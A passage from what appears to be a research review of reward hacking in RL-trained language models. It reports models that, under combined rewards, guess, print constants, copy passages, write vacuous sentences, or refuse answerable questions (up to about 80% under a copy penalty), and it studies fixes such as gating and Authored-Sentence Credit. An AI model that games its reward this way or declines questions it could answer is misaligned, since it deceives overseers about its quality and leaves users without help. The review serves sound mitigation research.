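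The model holds $\eta$ fixed, so the policy cannot learn to be short and right more often, which is what a developer usually hopes for. The theorem also describes the average update rather than updates from randomly sampled groups. The takeover can be extremely slow. With $\eta = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, it took a million steps from one starting point.

### Why a small weight may not help

Giving correctness a larger weight breaks the symmetry, so the theorem no longer applies. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the full attempt has an expected reward of 0.83 and the guess 0.19, so maximizing expected reward would lead to the full attempt. GRPO can still train the model to guess, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight whenever only the auxiliary term varies, as in the earlier example with a brevity reward of 0.1.

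If one response in a group of eight earns only the auxiliary term, with weight $w$, and the other seven earn nothing, its advantage is

$$\frac{w - w/8}{\sqrt{7}\,w/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65.$$

Such groups are common when problems are hard. Suppose the policy nearly always makes full attempts, a fifth of them succeed, short responses are never right, and a group of eight contains one short guess. The seven full attempts all fail 21% of the time, and the guess then gets an advantage of +2.65. In the other groups its advantage averages about −0.53. The overall average is about +0.13, so training makes guessing more common. This happens even at a weight of 0.001, where a full attempt has 200 times the expected reward of a guess.

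Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be, relative to the primary weight, before training ends in guessing. The table gives their results for $\eta = 0$. For Dr.GRPO, which omits the division, the limit is $\rho$.

| Success rate ρ | Dr.GRPO | GRPO, starting mostly with attempts | GRPO, starting mostly with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | any weight below 1 | any weight below 1 |
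| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | fails even at 0.001 |

The division makes GRPO more forgiving on easy problems and less forgiving on hard ones. A training set contains both, and the same weight has to be used for all of them. The calculation treats each prompt separately, but in a language model, habits learned on one problem carry over to others. Training on easy problems might therefore discourage guessing on hard ones, or guessing learned on hard problems might spread to easy ones.

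### The training runs

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, for 500 steps on hard math problems with a limit of 512 tokens per response. The primary term rewarded correctness. The auxiliary term gave a reward of 1 for either a response under 200 tokens or a negative final answer. The negative-answer reward represents a flaw in a grader. Only about 5% of the reference answers are negative, so a response can rarely earn both this reward and the one for correctness.

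They compared several aggregation rules. The minimum rule rewards a response only if it earns both terms, and the constraint rule adjusts the auxiliary term's weight during training. Gating counts the auxiliary term only when the answer is correct. MO-GRPO normalizes each term separately before adding them (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025). The table shows pass@4, the share of test problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

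| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Constraint | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
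| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Sum with Dr.GRPO | 0.174 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Gating | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

When the plain sum included a reward for brevity, both models ended up writing about nine tokens, enough for a guess in the required format. When it included a reward for negative answers instead, nearly every final answer was below zero.

The 4B model's score of 0.220 is still higher than before training. The untrained model averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so many of its answers were probably cut off, and even a bare guess did better. Training on correctness alone is therefore a more useful comparison, though part of its gain must also come from learning to finish within the limit.

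The plain sum and the weighted sum seem to have failed for different reasons. On the 4B model with the brevity reward, the policy trained on the plain sum got 20.7% of single answers right and always gave short responses, for an average reward of 1.21. The policy trained on correctness alone would have scored 0.70 on the same sum, so training found a policy that scored well. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the trained policy scored 0.28, while the correctness-only policy would have scored 0.47. Training on the weighted sum therefore failed to find a policy that scored higher on it, as expected if standardization removes the weights.

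One weighted run, on the 4B model with negative answers, did not collapse. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it reached 0.616, and only 4.1% of its final answers were negative, about the same as with gating. The 1.7B model collapsed at every auxiliary weight tried from 0.1 to 0.5, though smaller weights delayed the collapse. The larger model may have solved enough problems that few groups lacked a correct answer, or 500 steps may have been too few for it to collapse. When Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the plain sum with negative answers, its accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness-only training.

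In the program-writing runs, the primary term rewarded passing all the tests. With that reward alone, the 4B model had a pass@4 of 0.593. Adding a reward for running in under 60 milliseconds lowered it to 0.350, and adding one for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program managed, lowered it to 0.108. Example programs from the smaller model printed a constant without reading the input. The 60-millisecond reward still had some of its intended effect on the 4B model, raising the share of programs that were both correct and faster than a human-written reference solution from 16.4% to 20.1%.

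Results for brevity were also less uniform on Llama models, where the limit for a short answer was 128 tokens. Several ways of combining the rewards led to guesses without reasoning. Under the plain sum and the minimum, however, the 8B model reasoned within the limit, so it kept an accuracy of roughly 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.766 when rewarded for correctness alone. The negative-answer reward had no such exceptions, and the plain sum lowered pass@4 from above 0.92 to about 0.08 on both Llama models.

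These runs show that combining accurate scores can ruin the main one, but they did not directly test faithfulness. Every term was binary, the auxiliary rewards were synthetic, and one term was always the designated goal. No run measured whether sources supported an answer, whether a long answer was factual, or whether the written reasoning reflected what determined the result. Applying the theorem to faithfulness would first require showing that faithfulness is the harder term to earn. A score for support by documents may be the easier one, since a policy can raise it by copying.

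### Requiring both terms, or setting a target

Training on the minimum collapsed in three of the four math settings. The theorem's problem should not arise there, because a short wrong guess earns nothing. With brevity on the 4B model, 20.5% of responses were both right and short, compared with 33.2% under gated training. The gated policy would therefore have scored higher on the minimum than the policy trained on it.

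A likely explanation is that a long correct solution earns no reward under the minimum, so training removes the reasoning before the policy has learned to shorten it. Negative answers cause a different difficulty, because only the 5% of problems with a negative reference answer can earn any reward, and the 1.7B model stalled at 0.387.

The constraint follows a method that Moskovitz and colleagues published in 2024. As *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes it, the developer first trains policies on a reward model without a KL penalty and compares their scores with a more trusted measure, to find the point where further optimization stops helping. The developer then runs a second round of training that targets that point. A multiplier on each constraint rises or falls depending on how far the policy is from its target.

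Li and colleagues adapted the idea to their two binary terms. Their reward was $R_P + \nu R_A$, with $\nu$ starting at 0.5, and after each batch they updated

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \nu + 0.05\,(0.5 - \bar{R}_A)\},$$

where $\bar{R}_A$ is the share of responses that earned the auxiliary term. If every response is short, $\nu$ falls by 0.025 per batch and reaches zero in 20 batches. From then on, the policy trains on correctness alone.

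The 4B model never recovered. Its pass@4 was 0.222 at the end, although correctness had been the only active reward for most of the run. Presumably, once every response was a nine-token guess, the groups no longer contained solutions for GRPO to reinforce. If so, removing a bad term after a collapse may not be enough, and the developer would have to return to an earlier version of the model.

This was a limited test of the original method because the adaptation set a minimum share of short answers without discouraging a higher share, and it didn't use a measured stopping point.

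### Normalizing each term separately

Ichihara and colleagues started from a different problem, which is that reward terms often have different scales. They prove that, with large groups and uncorrelated terms, the correlation between a term and the GRPO advantage equals that term's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has one of about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Training then mostly follows the second term. MO-GRPO instead uses

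$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{ik} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{1k},\dots,r_{Gk})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{1k},\dots,r_{Gk})},$$

where $r_{ik}$ is the score of response $i$ on term $k$. Both correlations become $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, and a change in either term's units no longer matters.

The MO-GRPO translation experiments show the scale problem. Three small models were trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward term for accuracy (BLEURT, a learned metric) and one for the readability of the Japanese. A Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO exploited the fact that text without difficult Japanese words scored well on readability. In one example, it rewrote the English sentence in simpler English. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, which had no part in training, preferred its output to the untrained model's only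 35.6% of the time. MO-GRPO raised accuracy slightly, to 0.66, and won 68.8% of the comparisons.

In similar runs for Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. A large penalty for the wrong language cut the GRPO figure to 1.2% and raised GRPO's win rate to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. This repair to the faulty term removed most of the difference between the two methods. Rescaling the terms once before training also prevented the hacking on the Japanese task.

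Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, make another argument for normalizing terms separately. With two responses and two binary terms, GRPO gives the same pair of advantages whether the better response earned one term or both. GDPO normalizes each term first, so the advantages are twice as large when the better response earned both. It then standardizes the summed advantages across the whole batch so that adding terms doesn't inflate them.

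GDPO did better than GRPO in most of the comparisons. On a task where a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to call software tools, accuracy averaged 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs, and 80.7% of outputs were correctly formatted with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. GRPO without the division by standard deviation learned the task about as well as ordinary GRPO, but none of its outputs had the right format. The format term may have been too weak, because its score ranged only from 0 to 1 while the correctness score ranged from −3 to 3.

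On math problems with a 4,000-token limit on answers, GRPO and GDPO both reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more fully with GDPO. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 29.8% on AIME, a set of competition problems, and 91.5% of its answers exceeded the limit. GRPO lowered these figures to 23.1% and 10.8%, and GDPO lowered them to 29.4% and 6.5%.

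These positive results don't really contradict the collapses in Li and colleagues' runs. Many problems can be solved within 4,000 tokens, so compatibility is high, whereas 200 tokens often isn't enough. Binary terms also differ little in scale, so normalization has little to correct, and it can even reinforce the wrong behaviour. Suppose four responses in a group of eight are correct and one of the wrong ones has a negative answer. The plain sum gives all five the same advantage, 0.77. MO-GRPO gives each correct response 0.62 and the wrong one with the negative answer 1.65, because a term that only one response earns has a small standard deviation.

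The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, whose advantage depends on which term a response earned. In the mathematical model with $\rho = 0.9$ and groups of eight, MO-GRPO can preserve full attempts if $\eta$ is above about 0.18 and the policy already favours them. At lower values of $\eta$, the policy ends up guessing. Ichihara and colleagues note that treating objectives equally can be a problem when some matter more than others.

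GDPO lets the developer apply weights after normalization, which avoids part of the difficulty with GRPO. The lone guess in a group of eight gets $w\sqrt{7}$ before the batch step, so a small weight remains small. But when Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight from 1 on a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong answers barely changed at 0.75 or 0.5 and clearly rose only at 0.25. An easy term can evidently dominate even under a rule that preserves its weight. Li and colleagues did not test GDPO, or Dr.GRPO with a small weight, so their runs don't show whether such a rule would have prevented the collapses.

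### Counting the auxiliary term only for correct answers

Gating makes the auxiliary reward conditional on the primary one. In the version Li and colleagues call Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), the reward for two terms is

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer of any length earns 0, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. A short guess can no longer get a positive advantage by being short. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, every reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. In the two-term model, GRPO with this reward always ends in the full attempt for any $\lambda$ above zero, if $\eta$ is below 1 and full attempts sometimes succeed.

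The training runs fit this prediction. On the 4B model with brevity, gating gave a pass@4 of 0.581 and responses averaging 175 tokens, while correctness alone gave 0.634 and 310 tokens. With negative answers, there was no measurable loss. On the smaller model, accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as $\lambda$ changed from 0.25 to 4.

Pass@4 understates the loss in accuracy. Accuracy on single answers fell from 50.3% to 43.8% on the 4B model. Short wrong answers rose from about 8% of responses with correctness alone to about 37% with gating, even though the reward never gave credit for them. The policy apparently learned to be brief in general, including on problems where brevity hurt accuracy. On the 8B Llama model, accuracy was 0.627 with gated brevity and 0.766 with correctness alone.

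Liu and colleagues had already tested a reward with the same structure. They gave 1 for a correct answer and another 1 if it was also within the length limit, which under GRPO produces the same advantages as TAG at $\lambda = 1$. On AIME, gating the length reward in this way raised the trained 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. Combining gating with GDPO's normalization gave the best accuracy, and the only one above the model's 55.4% before training. However, gating also raised the share of answers over the length limit, from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO. With gating, lowering the weight on the length reward steadily relaxed the length constraint.

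Gating requires the developer to know which term to trust. Li and colleagues propose choosing it with short trial runs. They trained a separate copy of the model on each term alone for 300 steps, then measured the copy's KL divergence per token from the starting model on text the copy wrote. The term that moved the model least became the anchor, on which all the other terms depend.

The reasoning is that a trick such as always answering with the same negative number is very improbable under the starting model, so a copy that adopts it diverges a lot from that model. The copies trained on auxiliary terms diverged 2.8 to 23 times as much as those trained on correctness on the math problems, and 12 to 21 times as much on programs. The direction of the measurement matters because text from the starting model rarely contains the new trick. Measured on that text, the 4B model trained on brevity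 appeared to have diverged less than the one trained on correctness, 0.15 compared with 0.68.

A term can cause little drift and still be untrustworthy, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The trial runs reveal behaviour that is unusual for the starting model. If the model already pads its answers or states the obvious fairly often, a term that encourages more of this may cause little drift and could be chosen as the anchor. Gating would then make all the other terms depend on the faulty one.

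### What a KL penalty can guarantee

Li and colleagues also tested a potentially simpler defence, adding a KL penalty to the plain sum at two strengths to discourage the policy from adopting improbable tricks. With a coefficient of 0.01 the models collapsed as before, and with a coefficient of 1 they hardly learned anything. On the 4B model with brevity, the stronger penalty left accuracy at 5.4%, compared with 4.9% before training. Li and colleagues did not test values in between, which might offer a useful compromise.

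*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that for some rewards a small KL divergence guarantees nothing. The measured reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error in scoring it. The result depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

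Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed. Under the starting model, errors above 1,000 occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 in average reward. Raising the frequency of such errors from $q$ to $\alpha$ gives a KL divergence of roughly $\alpha \log(\alpha/q)$, which is about 0.09 here. With errors above a million, the policy gets the same gain by producing them only once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is about 0.0002. By using rarer and larger errors, a policy can reach any average reward, however high, while remaining almost identical to the starting model and without its responses being any better on average than before training.

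If errors above $t$ had a probability of $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain of 10 would require a divergence of about 10, however large the errors were. For such light-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues prove that a small divergence permits only a small change in average reward. They also prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy under the penalty reaches any level of true value once the penalty is weak enough. They doubt that error and true value are independent in practice.

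The negative result shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring random and model-written text, and the results were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores under one of the models. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised average reward by less than 0.03, a small gain for a KL divergence of about 13.

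Heavy tails can't explain the collapses on math and programs, because no response there could earn more than 2 under the plain sum. The result is more relevant to terms without a maximum, such as a raw count of supported claims or the output of a learned reward model. Capping such a term prevents this failure, though the brevity runs show that a bounded reward can still fail badly.

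## Training runs on answers from supplied documents

In the math and programming runs, the policy gave up a hard main goal for an easy side goal. The risk is different when answers are drawn from documents, because the reward for being supported by the documents can itself be the easy one to earn. A policy can earn it by copying, by leaving things out, or by writing sentences so bland that no checker would reject them. Researchers saw early signs of this in summarization.

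### Entailment rewards in summarization

Early rewards for summarization measured word overlap with a human-written reference summary, usually with the ROUGE family of metrics. A summary can share many words with the reference and still contradict the article. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) therefore added a second reward, the average probability that the reference entails each sentence of the new summary. They multiplied this average by the length of the summary divided by the length of the reference, because very short sentences got misleadingly high scores. They alternated between the two rewards from batch to batch rather than adding them together, so they didn't have to choose weights.

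On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, training on both the ROUGE and entailment rewards gave a ROUGE-L score of 37.13, compared with 36.66 for ROUGE alone. The entailment score rose only from 27.2% before reinforcement learning to 29.0% after training on the entailment reward. Copying did not increase, but the models already copied heavily, and only about one in ten of their four-word sequences was new. Because the entailment score rose so little, the experiment provides little evidence of how a policy behaves when it strongly optimizes an entailment reward.

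Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, optimized much harder. They used XSum, a set of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. For an article $x$ and summary $y$, the reward was

$$(1-\alpha)\,\log p_{\text{ent}}(x,y)\;-\;\alpha\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

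where $p_{\text{ent}}$ is a classifier's probability that the article entails the summary, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ the model before reinforcement learning. The table shows results for an 11-billion-parameter model. The two trained versions also differ in sampling temperature.

| Measure | Before | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
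| Supported by the article, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Contains the important information, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Share of tokens that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |

Human raters confirmed a large gain in faithfulness to the source, but the final level was much lower than the classifier reported. In 39 of 100 summaries from the α = 0.1 model, most raters found something the article didn't support. In 28 of those, the error was a small addition such as a name or a job title. For example, one summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The classifier, which served as the reward model, had accepted most of these additions, so training couldn't remove them.

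Training made the summaries less detailed. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, such as the offence for which the police had arrested two people. In 13 it had chosen a vaguer description, such as astronauts having "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Raters nevertheless judged the shorter summaries better at conveying what mattered. Much of the lost detail was probably invented, since raters found support for only 23.6% of the reference summaries on which the model had learned to summarize.

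Despite the KL penalty, a model with 220 million parameters raised its entailment reward by writing summaries half as long as the references. Models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed the length of their summaries only slightly.

### Why the score rises with copying

One-sentence summaries leave little room for these habits to develop. Pham and colleagues studied long answers, rewarded by the share of sentences that a checker finds supported. They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in exact matches of five or more words with the passages. They count all other sentences as written by the model itself, and call them "authored".

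Let $\rho$ again be the share of copied sentences, not the success rate of the two-term model, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the checker accepts. The reward is the average of these two acceptance rates, weighted by how many sentences of each kind the answer contains:

$$R = (1-\rho)\,s_a + \rho\,s_c.$$

This rearranges to the formula given earlier, $s_a$ plus $\rho$ times the gap $s_c - s_a$. If the gap is positive, each sentence that the policy copies instead of writing raises the expected reward of an $n$-sentence answer by $(s_c - s_a)/n$. Before any training on the reward, Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers. The training checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences the model wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied, so $R = 0.847 + 0.111\rho$. Increasing the copied share from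 20% to 80% raises the reward from 0.869 to 0.936. The incentive to copy is strongest where a model's own writing is least reliable. The slope was only 0.025 for the same model on ClapNQ, where it seldom made errors, and 0.23 for Llama-3.2-3B on ELI5, a set of questions that ask for explanations.

In a ten-sentence answer on ASQA, one more copied sentence adds about 0.011 to the reward. GRPO's standardization can turn even this small increase into a large advantage. Like any precision score, the reward also rises when the policy leaves out doubtful sentences.

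### What training on the score produced

Pham and colleagues trained on ASQA questions, each with five passages, and on questions from another collection, RAGTruth. They prompted the model to give a complete answer "in your own words" and to admit it if the passages didn't contain the answer. The reward measured neither completeness nor wording. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with plain GRPO, with a KL penalty, and with a penalty on copied words. They also used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of existing answers, and labelled the answer with the higher faithfulness score as the preferred one.

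In the table, exact match is the share of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the response. The vacuous share is the proportion of supported self-written sentences that the checker would also accept if given only the question.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
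| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

Plain GRPO nearly reached the maximum reward, and by the end of training 81% of its answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying alone wouldn't explain a score of 98.9, because the checker had rejected 4.2% of the copied sentences before training. The policy must also have learned which sentences the checker would accept, and at 14 words per answer it needed only one. Shorter answers contain fewer of the reference answers, so the fall in exact match measures lost content and doesn't mean that the remaining statements were less accurate.

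Llama-3.1-8B exploited the same reward differently, by converging on sentences like "A film was made." and "A song was released." These received a reward of 99.8 with an exact match of 0.5. The model's copied share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a developer monitoring only copying would have seen an improvement.

The KL penalty kept the Qwen model's copying level steady, but answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. The effect was larger on questions from outside the training data. On ELI5, refusals rose from 4.3% before training to 45.9%. On the Llama models, the KL-penalized policy copied more instead. Pham and colleagues argue that no coefficient would have solved this. In the textbook formula, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the starting probability of an answer with reward $R$ by $e^{R/\beta}$. At their setting of $\beta =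 0.04$, an answer that scores 1 gains a factor of about 150 over one that scores 0.8 (GRPO's standardization changes the scale). A larger $\beta$ shrinks this factor, but it reduces the benefits of training as well as the exploitation. The formula doesn't rule out a coefficient that balances the two better, and Pham and colleagues tested only 0.04 and zero.

The copy penalty changed the reward to $R - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the share of copied words. The weight $\lambda$ was set to the gap $s_c - s_a$ on the training questions, 0.071 for this model, so that a copied sentence would earn no more than a self-written one. The policy then declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions. A statement that the passages don't contain the answer copies nothing, and the checker evidently tended to accept it, since the reward stayed at 92.0. Declining therefore satisfied both terms, but it was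 useless to anyone whose question had an answer.

Some refusals were not exploitation, because the prompt had asked the model to admit when the passages didn't answer a question. According to a separate judge model, the passages didn't answer the question in 79% of refusals under the KL penalty. Under the copy penalty, however, 47% of refusals concerned questions that the passages answered at least in part.

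The DPO result shows that the preference for copying doesn't depend on GRPO. Copying rose from 38.8% to 44.9% even when Pham and colleagues trained on pairs whose two answers contained almost equal amounts of copying. This is probably because the checker is more likely to accept sentences that are closer to the source, even if they aren't copied. When they divided self-written sentences into thirds by similarity to the nearest passage sentence, the checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third and 91.4% of the most similar.

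### Authored-Sentence Credit

GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage. Suppose a group has two answers. One has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and gets a reward of 1. The other has two well-supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence, and gets 0.67. After standardization, training reinforces the whole first answer, including the copied sentence, and discourages the whole second answer, including its two good sentences. In samples from the untrained models, among sentences whose probability it changed, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones, 75.5% of the good self-written ones, 58.8% of the vacuous ones and 20.7% of the unsupported ones. It separated unsupported sentences from the rest well but hardly distinguished copied sentences from good self-written ones.

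Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), the remedy Pham and colleagues propose, changes both what earns reward and how training compares it. Sentence $y_s$ earns

$$r_s = \mathbf{1}[c(y_s) < \tau]\;\cdot\;\mathbf{1}[g(y_s,q) < \kappa]\;\cdot\;\max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln g(y_s,D)}{\ln \kappa}\right\},$$

where $c(y_s)$ is the sentence's share of copied words, $g$ the checker's probability of support, $q$ the question and $D$ the documents, with $\tau = \kappa = 0.5$. A copied sentence earns nothing, and neither does one that the checker accepts from the question alone. Any other sentence earns more as the checker becomes more confident: 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.49 at 0.7 and 0.85 at 0.9.

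ASC then standardizes these credits across all the sentences from every answer in the group. Suppose for simplicity that the four good sentences in the two-answer example each earn 1, while the copied sentence and the unsupported one earn 0. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the good sentences each get +0.71 and the other two get −1.41, whichever answer they appear in. A sentence that fails any test always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earned credit.

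### Results over twenty settings

Pham and colleagues trained four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. They compared ASC with the two penalties and with a plain sentence-level reward, which gives 1 to any supported sentence, copied or not. A held-out judge, Gemma-4-31B, decided whether the passages supported each self-written sentence. The table gives averages over the five sets for Qwen3.5-9B.

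| Training | Self-written sentences without support | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Copied words | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

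The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate, because its policy declines four questions in five and so has few chances to make a mistake. ASC lowered the error rate in all 20 settings, by a median of 38%, while the number of supported self-written sentences rose by a median of 46%. The number of unsupported sentences per answer also fell in 16 settings, so the error rate fell not only because the answers had more supported sentences. Of the 20 reductions in error rate, 14 were individually statistically significant.

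Averaged over the five sets, the plain sentence reward had a lower error rate than ASC on the other three models, for instance 4.5% compared with 5.4% on Qwen3.5-4B. Pham and colleagues exclude a result from their ranking if the policy took a shortcut, which they define as a rise of more than 3 percentage points in copying, vacuous sentences or refusals, or a fall of more than 15% in length. By this rule, the baselines took a shortcut in 55 of 60 cases and ASC in none. But the sentence reward typically raised copying by only 3.8 points, just over the limit. With a tolerance of 10 points, ASC has the lowest error rate among the ranked results in only 8 of the 20 settings, instead of 18. Its clearest advantage is therefore that it produces more supported writing without these shortcuts, while its advantage in error rate depends on how much extra copying one tolerates.

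Two annotators confirmed the direction of the result. Without knowing which model had written what, they labeled one self-written sentence from each model's answer to each of 250 ELI5 questions. They found 33.2% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% after ASC, a reduction of about a quarter. The Gemma judge had measured a 38% reduction for the same model on the same set. In comparisons of whole answers, the annotators preferred ASC to the original model 22 times and the original 12 times, with 41 ties. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance roughly one time in eight. They preferred ASC to GRPO with the KL penalty 28 times and GRPO 14 times.

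Two judge models rated ASC's answers about equal to the original model's, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. They rated the answers from models trained with either penalty clearly below the original model's, although training with either penalty had raised the reward. Across the 20 settings, GRPO with a KL penalty averaged a reward of 92.7 and ASC averaged 90.6, so readers and judges preferred the answers from the policy with the lower faithfulness score.

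### Which parts of ASC matter

Removing one part at a time on Qwen3.5-9B brought back the corresponding problem. The table again gives averages over the five sets of questions.

| Version | Self-written sentences without support | Copied words | Vacuous | Supported self-written sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASC | 2.9% | 22.2% | 13.3% | 3.0 |
| Without the copy test | 2.5% | 33.3% | 11.2% | 2.6 |
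| Without the vacuity test | 4.0% | 21.3% | 19.1% | 2.9 |
| One advantage per answer | 4.0% | 25.1% | 18.3% | 3.3 |
| All-or-nothing credit | 3.5% | 20.9% | 12.8% | 3.0 |

Without the copy test, the policy copied more than it had before training. Its error rate fell slightly, but it wrote fewer sentences of its own. Without the vacuity test, the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists, doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%, even though the test's purpose wouldn't suggest an effect on accuracy. Comparing whole answers instead of sentences produced more supported sentences but also more errors, as one would expect if the numbers of good and bad sentences rise together.

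The copy test only matches words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. A policy could learn to change just enough words to pass. ASC's policies didn't do so in these runs. Among their self-written sentences, 9.2% fell just below the copying threshold, compared with 11.3% before training, and they wrote fewer near-copies in 17 of the 20 settings. Longer training might give a different result, as might a model larger than 9 billion parameters, the biggest tested. Each baseline had only one training run, so differences between methods may partly reflect chance.

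ASC also discourages correct refusals. A refusal normally earns no credit, and ASC answered most of the questions that the original model rightly declined. On 181 such questions, the judge usually preferred the refusal, giving ASC a win rate of 32.3%. Pham and colleagues suggest adding an objective for justified refusals, which would bring back the problem of balancing terms.

### When copying is what the user wants

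Long and colleagues (2026), whom Pham and colleagues cite, take the opposite approach and train models to copy more from the documents so that they hallucinate less. This seems right for some uses. A patient checking a dose or a lawyer checking a clause may well prefer the exact wording to a paraphrase that is correct most of the time. Sentences the model writes itself are useful when an answer has to combine passages, explain them or adapt them to the question, as answers to ELI5 and ExpertQA questions usually must.

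Plain faithfulness rewards do not seem to be enough to train a system that quotes well, although Pham and colleagues say they already deliver the verbatim quotation that suits some applications. After plain GRPO, Qwen3.5-9B copied only 14 words and gave about two fifths fewer of the reference answers than before. A developer who wants a system that quotes well still has to reward it for choosing the sentences that answer the question. Quotation can also mislead when it leaves out a qualification. If a leaflet gives a dose in one sentence and an exception for children in the next, an answer that copies only the first sentence gets full marks from the checker.

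### Separate reward models for separate errors

A reward can also include what the faithfulness score omits. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had annotators mark errors in answers to ASQA questions with supplied passages. They then trained three reward models, each on a different kind of error and a different length of text:

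- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, scored for every clause-sized piece of a sentence;
- incorrect or unverifiable statements, scored for every sentence;
- missing information, scored once for the whole answer.

The annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one, so the models score whole segments. They agreed more on these sentence-level judgments than on which of two answers was better overall.

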